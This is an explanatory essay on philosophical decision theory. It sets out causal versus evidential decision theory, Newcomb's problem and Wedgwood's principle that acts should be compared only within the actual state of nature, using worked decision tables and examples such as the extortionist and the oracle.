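# Should a decision rule compare acts only within the actual state, or across counterfactual states?

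## Decision tables, states of nature and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The outcome of almost every choice depends partly on facts that the choice cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather or something another person has already done. Decision theorists call a full specification of these facts a *state of nature*, or *state* for short. Exactly one state obtains, the *actual state*, and the agent usually doesn't know which one it is.

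The standard rules of choice handle this ignorance by averaging over all the states that might be actual. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood thinks part of that practice is a mistake, because an act's merit in a state depends only on how it compares with the other acts in that state (Gandalf's principle). Whether he is right makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it matters in unusual cases where an agent's choice is evidence about a state that the choice can't influence. Newcomb's problem is the oldest of these cases.

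### Acts, states and expected value

Suppose someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this choice as a table with acts as rows and states as columns. Each cell contains the value of the outcome of that act in that state.

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
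|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The *expected value* of an act is the average of the values in its row, weighted by the probability of each column. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, so the walker should take the umbrella.

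The numbers must show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank. The encyclopedia entry repeats the example with 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk with free hands. The outcomes rank as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, by 4.4 to 4.

The margin can also be calculated from the differences within each state. Taking the umbrella gains 5 if it rains and loses 5 if it doesn't, and 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, the same margin as before. This method uses only *difference comparisons*, which weigh how much better one act is in the rain against how much worse it is in the dry. A *level comparison* would compare the value of an act in one state with the value of an act in another, such as the 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella and the 5 for a wet walk with it. In the umbrella case, it makes no difference which kind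 of comparison the walker uses.

Sometimes a table yields an answer without any probabilities. One act *dominates* another if it is better in every column. Dominance arguments are powerful, but they can mislead because the result depends on how one draws the columns. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who uses the columns "will pass" and "won't pass" to decide whether to study for an exam. Not studying is more fun in both columns, so it dominates. The student has overlooked that studying raises the chance of passing. If that chance is 90% with studying and 20% without, then on the values Schwarz assigns, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

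So the states must be independent of the acts, and independence can be understood in two ways. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if choosing the act should not change the agent's confidence that the state obtains. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor indicates it, so rain is independent of it in both senses. Much of the dispute in decision theory is about cases where a state is independent of an act in one sense but not the other.

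In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells build the causal reading into a definition. One act *causally dominates* another if it is better in every one of a set of states that the agent knows the choice cannot causally affect. They define an act's *actual value* as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. When the states are causally independent of the choice, the actual state would have obtained whatever the agent did, so an act's actual value is its value in that state's column. A causally dominant act therefore always has the higher actual value. Plain dominance does not guarantee this, because the choice may affect which state obtains, as it does in the student's case.

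### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

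| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column, and nothing the agent does now can change what the predictor did yesterday, so two-boxing causally dominates. But 99% of one-boxers get a million dollars, and 99% of two-boxers get a thousand. Nozick reported that he tried the problem on many friends and students, and that almost all of them found the answer obvious but they split about evenly over what it was. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) discusses his report.

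Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, consider a table with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither dominates, and a 99% weight on the "correct" column makes one-boxing look clearly better. But these columns are not states of nature on the causal reading, because the choice partly determines which column is actual. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, the agent makes the forecast correct by one-boxing and mistaken by two-boxing. Treating the columns as states therefore repeats the student's error.

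### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two main theories share a recipe and disagree about the weights. Write K for a state, V(A, K) for the value of act A in state K, Pr(K) for the plain probability of the state, and Pr(K | A) for its probability given that the agent does A. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by

CDT value of A = Σ Pr(K) × V(A, K)

and *evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks them by

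EDT value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × V(A, K),

where each sum runs over all the states. If the act is no evidence about the state, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) and the formulas give the same number.

In Newcomb's problem the act is very strong evidence. Given one-boxing, the probability of the million is 0.99; given two-boxing, it is 0.01. So the EDT values are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
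- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow uses a predictor with 51% accuracy and a sure prize of $10,000. One-boxing still has the higher expected value under EDT, at $510,000 compared with $500,000 for two-boxing.

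CDT uses the unconditional probability p that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is.

Gallow explains that p depends on how likely the agent thinks each act is. The agent should be 99% confident that the million is in the opaque box if she is sure she will one-box, and 1% confident if she is sure she will two-box.

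| Agent's confidence of one-boxing | Probability of the million | CDT value of one-boxing | CDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

CDT compares the two acts within a single row of this table, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. EDT compares the $990,000 in the bottom row with the $11,000 in the top row. The calculations differ only because EDT scores each act by the beliefs the agent would have after learning they had chosen it, so it uses different beliefs about what is in the box for each act.

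CDT grew out of this puzzle, which Nozick had framed as a clash between dominance and expected value. In his *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 and published in 1980, Stalnaker proposed using the probability that an outcome *would* follow if one did the act. Gibbard and Harper developed this proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Brian Skyrms and David Lewis then moved the causal information into the states, which gives the sum over K above. Gallow shows in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the different versions coincide in straightforward cases like this one.

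Causal theorists complain that one-boxers arrange good news for themselves without making anything better. One-boxers reply that two-boxers end up poor, an objection Lewis discusses in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. The dispute also arises in less fanciful cases. Schwarz considers one in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. Suppose smoking adds 1 to the value of any outcome, cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining. Smoking then has an EDT value of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT favours abstaining even though smoking is pleasant and does no harm.

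Defenders of EDT have a decent answer to the smoking case. The gene works by producing a desire to smoke, which the agent can feel before choosing. Once the agent has taken that desire into account, smoking is no further evidence about the gene, so EDT favours smoking too. Gallow doubts that this "tickle defence" works in general, because people do not always know their own beliefs and desires by introspection, or know how these will lead them to act. In Newcomb's problem as usually stated, the agent's choice is still evidence about the prediction.

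### Three questions about comparing across states

The question of whether a decision rule may "compare across states" can be read in three ways, and answering it in one sense does not commit anyone to an answer in the others.

Wedgwood holds that only the actual state settles which act is objectively right, meaning best in light of all the facts, including those the agent doesn't have. If it rains, taking the umbrella was right, however pleasant a walk without it would have been in dry weather. Many of his opponents can agree. Spencer and Wells point out that the CDT value and the EDT value can both serve as estimates of an act's actual value. The CDT value is the agent's expectation of that actual value, and the EDT value is the expectation on the assumption that the agent chooses the act. An evidential theorist can therefore accept Wedgwood's view of objective rightness but disagree about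 how to estimate an act's actual value.

This is awkward for the evidential theorist. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there. So the agent already knows that taking both boxes is objectively right, but EDT favours taking only the opaque box.

It can be rational to choose an act that is certain not to be objectively right. Suppose the walker could also take a huge golf umbrella, worth 7 in the rain and 0 in the dry. The ordinary umbrella would then be best in neither state, because the golf umbrella is better in the rain and no umbrella is better in the dry. It would still have the highest expected value, at 5 against 4.2 for the golf umbrella and 4 for no umbrella. The friend's advice has more force in Newcomb's problem because the agent there knows which act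 is objectively right, whereas the walker doesn't and has to hedge.

*Under uncertainty, may an agent compare levels of value in different states?* CDT never needs to. Its margin between two acts A and B is

Σ Pr(K) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)],

and the square brackets contain only differences within a state. Wedgwood makes this point in CDT's favour. The EDT margin does not reduce to differences in the same way whenever the two acts carry different weights for the same state.

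Suppose we add a sponsor to Newcomb's problem who pays the agent an extra $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast two-boxing, whatever the agent now does. Both cells in the "empty" column go up by $1,000,000. Two-boxing is still $1,000 better in each state, so the CDT margin is still $1,000. But the EDT values become $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing, so the EDT agent switches to taking both boxes. Only the value of one state relative to the other has changed, and Wedgwood thinks that should make no difference to the choice. A defender of EDT will say that it should, because the choice is excellent evidence about which state the agent is in.

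Even Wedgwood allows some comparisons across states. The walker has to weigh a gain of 5 in the rain against a loss of 5 in the dry, and a rule that excluded comparisons of such differences could not be used to choose between acts whenever no act dominates.

Neither CDT nor EDT gives any weight to states that the agent already knows do not obtain. A walker who looks out of the window and sees rain gives the dry column a probability of zero, so it drops out of the sum. Likewise, if the opaque box turned transparent and the agent saw the million, both formulas would give $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright, who would one-box if all they knew was how much one-boxers and two-boxers make on average, say they would take both boxes once they could see inside. Both theories average over states that may turn out not to be actual, but only while the agent cannot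 rule them out. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) introduced functional decision theory, which differs from both on this point. It ranks outputs of the agent's decision procedure by what would follow wherever anyone runs or models that procedure, including in situations the agent can see are not the actual one.

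## The argument that only the actual state matters

Wedgwood takes his argument from a conversation in *The Lord of the Rings*. The hobbit Frodo learns that the Dark Lord Sauron has returned and that he himself now owns Sauron's ring, and he wishes that none of this had happened in his time. The wizard Gandalf replies that everyone who lives through such times wishes the same, but that all they can decide is how to use the time they have. Wedgwood takes this "time" to be the actual state of nature. He admits that Gandalf's remark is little more than a truism. His argument from it has four steps:

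1. Wishing for a better state is different from deciding what to do.
2. An agent can do nothing to affect which state is actual.
3. So the objectively right act is whichever available act is best in the actual state.
4. So an agent who doesn't know which state is actual should still ignore how good one state is compared with another, and consider only how much better or worse the acts are than each other within each state.

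### Wishes, control and objective rightness

The claim about wishes depends on the claim about control. Some wishes do bear on what to do. Someone who wishes she were fitter, for example, can take up running. Frodo's wish has no bearing on what he should do because he can't undo Sauron's return.

Wedgwood defines states as beyond the agent's control, so no one can dispute that they are. A critic can still deny that a particular fact, such as a prediction about the agent, belongs to the state.

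The definition matters, as the case of the student deciding whether to study shows. Suppose she finds out that passing would commit her to a course she'd hate, which takes 10 off the value of both outcomes in the "will pass" column. The difference between studying and not studying within that column doesn't change. But she is 90% likely to pass if she studies and 20% likely if she doesn't, so the expected value of studying falls by 9, to −8.9, while the expected value of not studying falls by only 2, to −2.6, and she should no longer study. The value of passing affects her decision because she can affect whether she passes. Gandalf's principle is therefore plausible only for columns that the agent can't affect.

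The claim about objective rightness is hard to dispute, mainly because it commits Wedgwood to so little. Suppose a drunk driver gets home safely and saves the price of a taxi. Driving was objectively right in Wedgwood's sense, because in the actual state it turned out better than taking a taxi would have. It was also reckless, which shows that an agent can choose the objectively right act by pure luck.

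The argument also doesn't depend on what makes one outcome better than another. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximise expected objective goodness rather than a measure of the agent's preferences, but Gandalf's point applies to both measures.

### Boxes like Miners

The drunk driver did what was objectively right and was still irrational. An act can also be rational but objectively wrong, as when the walker takes the ordinary umbrella knowing that some other choice would turn out better. Spencer and Wells give a simpler case, Boxes like Miners, named after a puzzle about a rescuer who doesn't know which of two shafts some trapped miners are in. An agent must choose exactly one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9 and that one of the other two contains $10 and the other nothing, but she doesn't know which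 is which.

| | The $10 is on the left | The $10 is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | $10 | $0 |
| Take the middle box | $9 | $9 |
| Take the right box | $0 | $10 |

The $10 is in the right-hand box, so taking that box is objectively right. But Spencer and Wells think the agent is rationally required to take the middle box, even though she knows for certain that another box is better, and this seems correct. If she thinks the two states are equally likely, the middle box is worth $9 to her and each of the others is worth $5 on average.

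So she can't simply aim at the best act in the actual state. If she maximised her chance of picking the best box, she would take the left or the right box, which each have a 50% chance of being best, while the middle box has none. This would be a mistake because it ignores how much better or worse each box is. The middle box is $9 better than the right box in one state and $1 worse in the other, so it is $4 better on average (0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4). She should choose the right box only if she is more than 90% confident that it holds the $10.

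Another way to apply Gandalf's principle would be to act as if the most likely state were the actual one. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, tests this idea on a choice between three options:

| | State A (51%) | State B (49%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 110 | −1,000 | −433.9 |
| Option b | 80 | 110 | 94.7 |
| Option c | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Option a is best in the likelier state, but only by 10, and in the other state it is 1,110 worse than option b. Robert rejects the rule because of this case, but he points out that the rule is consistent with Gandalf's principle, since it never compares levels in different states. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore still needs a way to weigh the differences in one state against those in another.

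In the published version of his paper, which Robert quotes, Wedgwood moves from objective rightness to rational choice under uncertainty by starting with an agent who is certain which state is actual. This agent doesn't need to know whether the state is nice or nasty, because the same act is best either way. Wedgwood suggests that an uncertain agent doesn't need to know this either, and tentatively concludes that only the differences between acts within a state seem to matter.

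Something can be irrelevant under certainty but relevant under uncertainty, which weakens the inference. An agent who is certain that the $10 is on the right should take the right box whether the middle box is $1 worse or $9 worse, so she doesn't need to know which it is. But the sizes of the differences matter a great deal once she is uncertain, as Wedgwood agrees. He needs a reason to think that levels aren't like this as well.

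The best reason to compare acts only within the actual state is that the agent has no control over which state she is in. The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives this reason when explaining Wedgwood's view that what matters is how much better or worse we could have done in the same state. If the $10 is on the right, the agent's choice can only move her between the outcomes in the right-hand column. The differences between those outcomes measure what her choice could gain or lose her, while their levels also include whatever she would have got regardless.

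Two-boxers don't have to accept that only differences count under uncertainty. In their defense of two-boxing, Spencer and Wells hold that actual value can guide a choice only if the agent is in a position to know that a particular option has the highest actual value, and would still be in a position to know this on the assumption that she chooses it. Two-boxing meets this condition in Newcomb's problem, but no option in Boxes like Miners does.

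### Adding a constant to one state

Gandalf's principle can be made exact. For each state K, pick any number c(K) and add it to the value of every act in that state:

V*(A, K) = V(A, K) + c(K)

The agent's probabilities stay the same. A decision rule respects Gandalf's principle if it always ranks the acts in the same order before and after this change.

This is equivalent to requiring that the ranking depend only on differences in value between acts within each state. Adding c(K) to the value of every act in state K preserves those differences, since V*(A, K) − V*(B, K) = V(A, K) − V(B, K). Conversely, if two tables have the same differences in every column, one is the other with a constant added to each column, so a rule that ignores such constants must rank the acts the same way in both.

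CDT passes this test. After the change, the CDT value of A is

Σ Pr(K) × [V(A, K) + c(K)] = (old CDT value of A) + Σ Pr(K) × c(K).

The last term is the same for every act. All the CDT values go up or down together, so the ranking can't change.

EDT fails whenever one act is better evidence for some state than another act is. The EDT value of A after the change is

Σ Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) + c(K)] = (old EDT value of A) + Σ Pr(K | A) × c(K),

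and here the last term can differ from act to act. Suppose that a state L is more likely given A than given B, and add a constant c to that state alone. A's lead over B changes by

c × [Pr(L | A) − Pr(L | B)].

The bracket is positive, so a large enough deduction from state L will put A behind B, however far ahead it was.

Adding the sponsor's $1,000,000 to the "empty" column reversed EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Subtracting $1,000,000 from the "full" column instead has the same effect. Suppose that a creditor will take $1,000,000 from the agent if the opaque box was full, whatever she chooses.

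| | Opaque box was full | Opaque box was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $0 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The deduction lowers the EDT value of one-boxing from $990,000 to $0 and that of two-boxing from $11,000 to $1,000, so an EDT agent who would have taken only the opaque box now takes both. Any deduction above about $998,980 would reverse the choice, because one-boxing was ahead by $979,000 and a full box is 98 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

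Some rules fail the test even when the agent's choice is no evidence about the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. A risk-averse agent may care about levels. An extreme example is someone who always picks the act with the best worst-case outcome. In Boxes like Miners, she takes the middle box because it can't leave her with less than $9. Suppose she'll also receive $100 if the $10 is on the left, whichever box she takes. The right box then leaves her with $100 if the $10 is on the left and $10 if it's on the right, while the middle box leaves her with $109 or $9. She switches to the right box because its worst case is better, even though the differences between the boxes within each state haven't changed. Milder rules that give extra weight to an act's worse outcomes can switch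 in the same way.

This kind of caution isn't obviously foolish. People buy insurance because it pays out when things are going badly, and how badly things are going in a state depends on its level. Defenders of expected utility reply that the values in the table should already reflect this by assigning more value to an extra dollar when the agent is poor. If they are right, the cautious agent is counting the same worry twice. Otherwise, Gandalf's principle is too strong even for ordinary choices that nobody has predicted.

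### The parallel with utilitarianism

Wedgwood points out that CDT shares its structure with utilitarianism, which ranks policies by the total welfare they produce. If each state represents a group of people, and its probability represents that group's share of the population, then the CDT value of an act corresponds to average welfare under a policy. When the population size is fixed, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total.

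In 1973, the economist Amartya Sen observed that a utilitarian choosing for a fixed population doesn't need to know whether one person is better off than another. If a policy makes Ann 2 units worse off and Ben 3 units better off, total welfare rises by 1, whether Ann is rich or poor. The utilitarian only needs to know that Ann's units are the same size as Ben's. Likewise, Wedgwood notes that CDT would give the same advice even if the value scale had a different zero point in each state.

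The units still have to match across states. Suppose the sums in the left-hand column of Boxes like Miners were in cents rather than dollars. The middle box would be only 9 cents better than the right box in that state and still $1 worse in the other, so the agent should take the right box.

Wedgwood compares EDT to utilitarianism in cases where a policy can change the size of the population, because EDT's weights vary with the act. But those weights always add up to 1, so a closer comparison is to a policy that changes which people exist but not how many. One-boxing then corresponds to a population of 99 millionaires and one person with nothing, and two-boxing to 99 people with $1,000 each and one with $1,001,000. A utilitarian who could decide which population came to exist should choose the first, and would have to compare levels to do so. But taking one box doesn't create any full boxes,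 and a causal theorist would say that the one-boxer reasons as if it did.

The parallel shows what CDT ignores, but it doesn't prove that CDT is right to ignore it. Many people reject utilitarianism because they think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, so they would want to know whether Ann is a beggar. The cautious agent in Boxes like Miners is similarly concerned about bad states.

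### What causal decision theory takes from other states

CDT weighs differences in one state against differences in another, and it also allows states that aren't actual to affect what an agent should do. In Boxes like Miners, the $10 is in fact on the right. Suppose the right box would have held $8.50, instead of nothing, if the $10 had been on the left. The actual state is unchanged, but the right box is now worth $9.25 on average, so a CDT agent would take it instead of the $9 in the middle. She has to consider what would happen if the $10 were on the left because she doesn't know which side it is on.

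An agent can follow Gandalf's principle without using CDT's unconditional probabilities. Wedgwood's own rule uses EDT's conditional probabilities, but applies them to scores that measure each act's outcome in a state against a standard for that state.

### Managing the news

Wedgwood uses the principle to explain what he thinks is wrong with one-boxing. The usual argument for it compares the $1,000,000 that a one-boxer can expect with the $1,000 that a two-boxer can. These sums are in different columns, so this is a level comparison. In his view, a one-boxer chooses an act because it indicates that she is in a nice state, even though she cannot put herself in one.

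This complaint goes back to David Lewis (1988), who in *Causal decision theory* accuses noncausal decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he means acting to get good news about things one can't control.

The complaint doesn't apply to every kind of news. Gallow separates what an act indicates about facts it can't affect (K) from what it indicates about facts it can affect (C):

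EDT value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × Σ Pr(C | K, A) × V(A, K, C)

The first sum runs over the possible K and the second over the possible C. CDT replaces Pr(K | A) with Pr(K) and leaves the rest unchanged. For the student, passing the exam belongs to C, so a causal theorist counts the news that she is more likely to pass if she studies. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box belong to K, and Lewis objects to counting the kind of news that one-boxing gives about them.

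Evidentialists reply that an agent should care about the outcome she can expect from an act, and that one-boxing has by far the better expected outcome. Schwarz gives a formal version of this argument in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. The proposition "I take only the opaque box" could be true with a million dollars in the box (99%) or with nothing in it (1%). Its desirability is therefore $990,000, which is also the EDT value of one-boxing.

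Schwarz adds that even causal theorists tend to accept this account of desirability. They then have to say that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one, and he thinks the evidential view is, on the face of it, more plausible. Richard Jeffrey, the leading defender of EDT, went further and denied any real difference between preferring an act as a piece of news and preferring it as something to do. Gallow quotes him as saying, "you make the news".

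Someone who argues this way can accept the first three steps of Wedgwood's argument but denies the last, that only differences within states count under uncertainty. They think the agent is trying to work out how well things will go for her, and that she has no good reason to ignore the evidence her own choice gives her about this.

Lewis's charge that it is irrational to seek good news about things beyond one's control doesn't refute evidentialists. It holds only if an act's merits depend entirely on what the act can bring about, which is the point in dispute. Lewis acknowledges that many philosophers who understand Newcomb's problem very well disagree with him about it. Evidentialists often add that one-boxers end up richer, but Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any pair of theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

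Both sides have to accept something strange. Gallow, who would take both prizes, thinks that agents should sometimes be distressed to learn that they are choosing rationally, because the rational choice can be a sign that the world is bad. Evidentialists have to defend paying to stay ignorant. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes an exercise asking readers to show that an EDT agent would pay £500 not to find out what is in the opaque box.

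With a predictor who is 99% accurate, she would pay far more than that. If she looks inside, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor foresees this just as reliably, looking is strong evidence that the box is empty. The EDT value of looking is then $11,000 and that of not looking is $990,000, so she would pay any amount under $979,000 to keep the box closed until she has chosen. Distress over a fact that one can't change is at least familiar. It is harder to justify paying hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid learning what is in a box when neither the payment nor the knowledge can change its contents.

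## Which facts belong to the actual state

Gandalf's principle can't be applied until someone decides what counts as a state. If the states are badly chosen, comparing acts within a state can lead to absurd choices. Spencer and Wells illustrate this with the Extortionist case. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist whom she has excellent reason to trust offers to leave her windshield alone for $10. If she doesn't pay, he will smash it, and a new one will cost her $1,000.

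| | Windshield ends up broken | Windshield stays unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| Don't pay | −$1,000 | $0 |

Not paying is $10 better in each column. If these columns were states, Gandalf's principle would favour not paying, and by following it she would almost certainly lose $1,000 to save $10. She should pay, because her choice affects which column is actual.

The principle works if the columns describe how the extortionist is disposed to respond:

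| | He keeps his word | He smashes it regardless | He leaves it alone regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 | −$10 |
| Don't pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Her choice doesn't affect what kind of extortionist she has met. Paying is $990 better if he keeps his word and $10 worse otherwise, so she should pay if she is more than 1% confident that he will. Lewis's version of CDT uses states like these. Each of his "dependency hypotheses" specifies how everything the agent cares about depends causally on what she does.

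EDT gives the same answer with either table. Suppose the windshield has a 99% chance of surviving if she pays and a 1% chance if she doesn't. With the windshield columns, the EDT value of paying is −$20 and the EDT value of not paying is −$990. Redrawing the columns can't change these figures, because they depend only on how good each outcome is and how likely it is given the act. But CDT and Gandalf's principle need the right columns, so their defenders have to explain what makes columns right.

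### Causal, evidential and logical independence

The usual answer is that a fact belongs to the state only if it is independent of the agent's acts. But in Newcomb's problem, which facts qualify depends on whether the independence is causal, evidential or logical.

Spencer and Wells call a state causally independent of the choice if the agent knows, for each available act, that the state obtains if and only if it would obtain if she did that act. The contents of the opaque box meet this definition, because the predictor filled it or left it empty yesterday.

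Whether a fact belongs to the actual state depends on whether the agent can affect it, not on whether she would cause it. Gallow discusses an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which someone has already thrown a rock that will break a window. If the agent throws her own rock, it will knock the first one aside and cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever she does. Gallow argues that CDT is about what an agent can affect, so the breaking counts as settled and she has no reason to throw.

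The choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, but not about whether the predictor is correct, because the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose. If the columns of the decision table are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", one-boxing is $999,000 better in the first and $1,001,000 worse in the second. Its probability-weighted advantage is 0.99 × $999,000 − 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $979,000, which equals the difference between the EDT values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

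So EDT respects Gandalf's principle when the states are evidentially independent. If a sponsor pays the agent an extra $1,000,000 whenever the predictor is correct, both EDT values rise by $990,000 and the ranking stays the same. An evidentialist can therefore accept the principle as stated and still take one box, as long as she rejects Wedgwood's view of which facts make up a state.

Causal theorists deny that the predictor's accuracy belongs to the state, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is accurate. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), a paper on quantum theory, traces this disagreement to two different assumptions about freedom. One is that the past is the same in every possible world the agent could choose. The other is that the prediction is correct in all of those worlds, although she could have acted otherwise. Wedgwood's argument from control supports holding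 the past fixed.

Logical independence, in its simplest form, is weaker than either of these. It requires only that a state be consistent with every available act. "The box is full" passes, but "the box is full and the predictor is correct" fails because it implies that the agent takes one box. FDT uses a more demanding idea of logical dependence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that a deterministic decision procedure gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A forecast made by running the agent's procedure therefore depends on what that procedure outputs, so an FDT agent doesn't treat the contents of the box as fixed.

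### The value of an act nobody chose

Wedgwood's claim that the best act in the actual state is objectively right concerns acts the agent doesn't choose as well as the one she does. Spencer and Wells write the actual value of any act A as

av(A) = Σ T(A □→ O) × V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The expression A □→ O means that O would result if the agent did A, and T is 1 if this is true and 0 if it is false. If exactly one outcome would result, all the other terms vanish and av(A) is the value of that outcome.

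The column for the actual state gives an unchosen act's actual value only if that state would still have been actual had the act been chosen. Causal independence guarantees this, but without it the column can give the wrong value. Suppose the moviegoer refuses to pay and the extortionist smashes her windshield. In the "broken" column, paying is worth −$1,010. If she had paid, though, he would have left the windshield alone, so the actual value of paying was −$10.

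This definition relies on the word "would", which is ambiguous. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow imagines two people on top of a tall building with no net below. One tells the other that she would die if she jumped. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks sound true because the first speaker holds fixed the lack of a net, while the second holds fixed her lack of a death wish.

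The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and someone takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. She can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have got $1,000,000. She can also say that the opaque box was empty, so she would have got nothing. The actual value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 on the first reading and $0 on the second. CDT needs the second. That reading is clearly right for deciding whether to jump off a roof, but this doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, since an EDT agent who can see that there is no net won't jump either.

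Sometimes there may be no fact about what would have happened. In Gallow's example, a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose nobody will flip the coin unless the agent bets, and she doesn't. Perhaps it is true neither that she would have lost $99 nor that she would have lost $100. Every term in the formula is then zero, so the bet seems to be worth $0, the same as not betting.

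This is a problem for Stalnaker's version of CDT, which weights the value of each outcome by the probability that the act would result in it. When every act has an actual value, Stalnaker's rule is to maximise the expectation of that value. If there is always a fact about how the coin would have landed, even an undiscoverable one, the bet is worth −$99.50 and she should refuse it. Without such a fact, the rule wrongly permits the bet.

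Lewis didn't want to assume that these facts exist, so he used the chances that outcomes would have had. James Joyce, another causal theorist, doubts that even these chances are always definite. He thinks there is no answer to how likely it is that a child one never had would have grown up to be a dentist. Spencer and Wells consider defining actual value as an average weighted by chance, but they aren't sure that this broader quantity could still explain which choices are rational. Wedgwood's account of objective rightness faces the same difficulty. It must either include facts about unflipped coins in the actual state or allow an act's value within a state to be an average.

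In EDT, which Jeffrey developed, no quantity plays the role of actual value. Suppose the facts of each possible situation did fix a number for one-boxing, and the EDT value of one-boxing were always the agent's expectation of that number. Let W be a situation in which she takes both boxes. If she divides her confidence evenly between W and a situation in which she takes one box and gets $1,000,000, one-boxing has an EDT value of $1,000,000, because assuming that she takes one box rules out W. The number in W must then also be $1,000,000, or the average would be different. But if she instead divides her confidence between W and a situation in which she takes one box and gets nothing, the same reasoning shows that the number in W must be $0.

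As Spencer and Wells describe it, the EDT value of an act can still be an expectation of its actual value, on the assumption that the agent chooses it. But on that assumption, the act's actual value is just the value of what happens. Someone comparing acts within the actual state has to ask what an act would have been worth if the agent had chosen it in a situation where she didn't, and an EDT agent never needs to know this.

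### Facts about the future

The actual state can include future events that the choice doesn't affect, and it excludes past events that the choice does affect, so it isn't the same as the past. The difference matters when the agent has news from the future. Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines an agent who can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads and losing $50 if it lands tails. An oracle who accurately reports the future tells her that it will land tails. A version of CDT that uses only the coin's 50% chance of landing heads values the bet at $25 and so wrongly recommends it. Gallow instead holds fixed everything that is causally independent of her choice. Betting has no effect on how the coin lands, so the result belongs to the state even though it lies in the future,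 and she should expect to lose $50 if she bets.

In another of Gallow's cases, the agent and her sister each have a Christmas present. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle tells the agent that whichever present she puts a sticker on will turn out to contain the toy. The oracle has already spoken, but what the oracle said depends on where the agent will put the sticker. If she held the oracle's remark fixed, she would have a reason to put the sticker on her own present. Gallow instead holds fixed what is in the presents, so it makes no difference where she puts the sticker.

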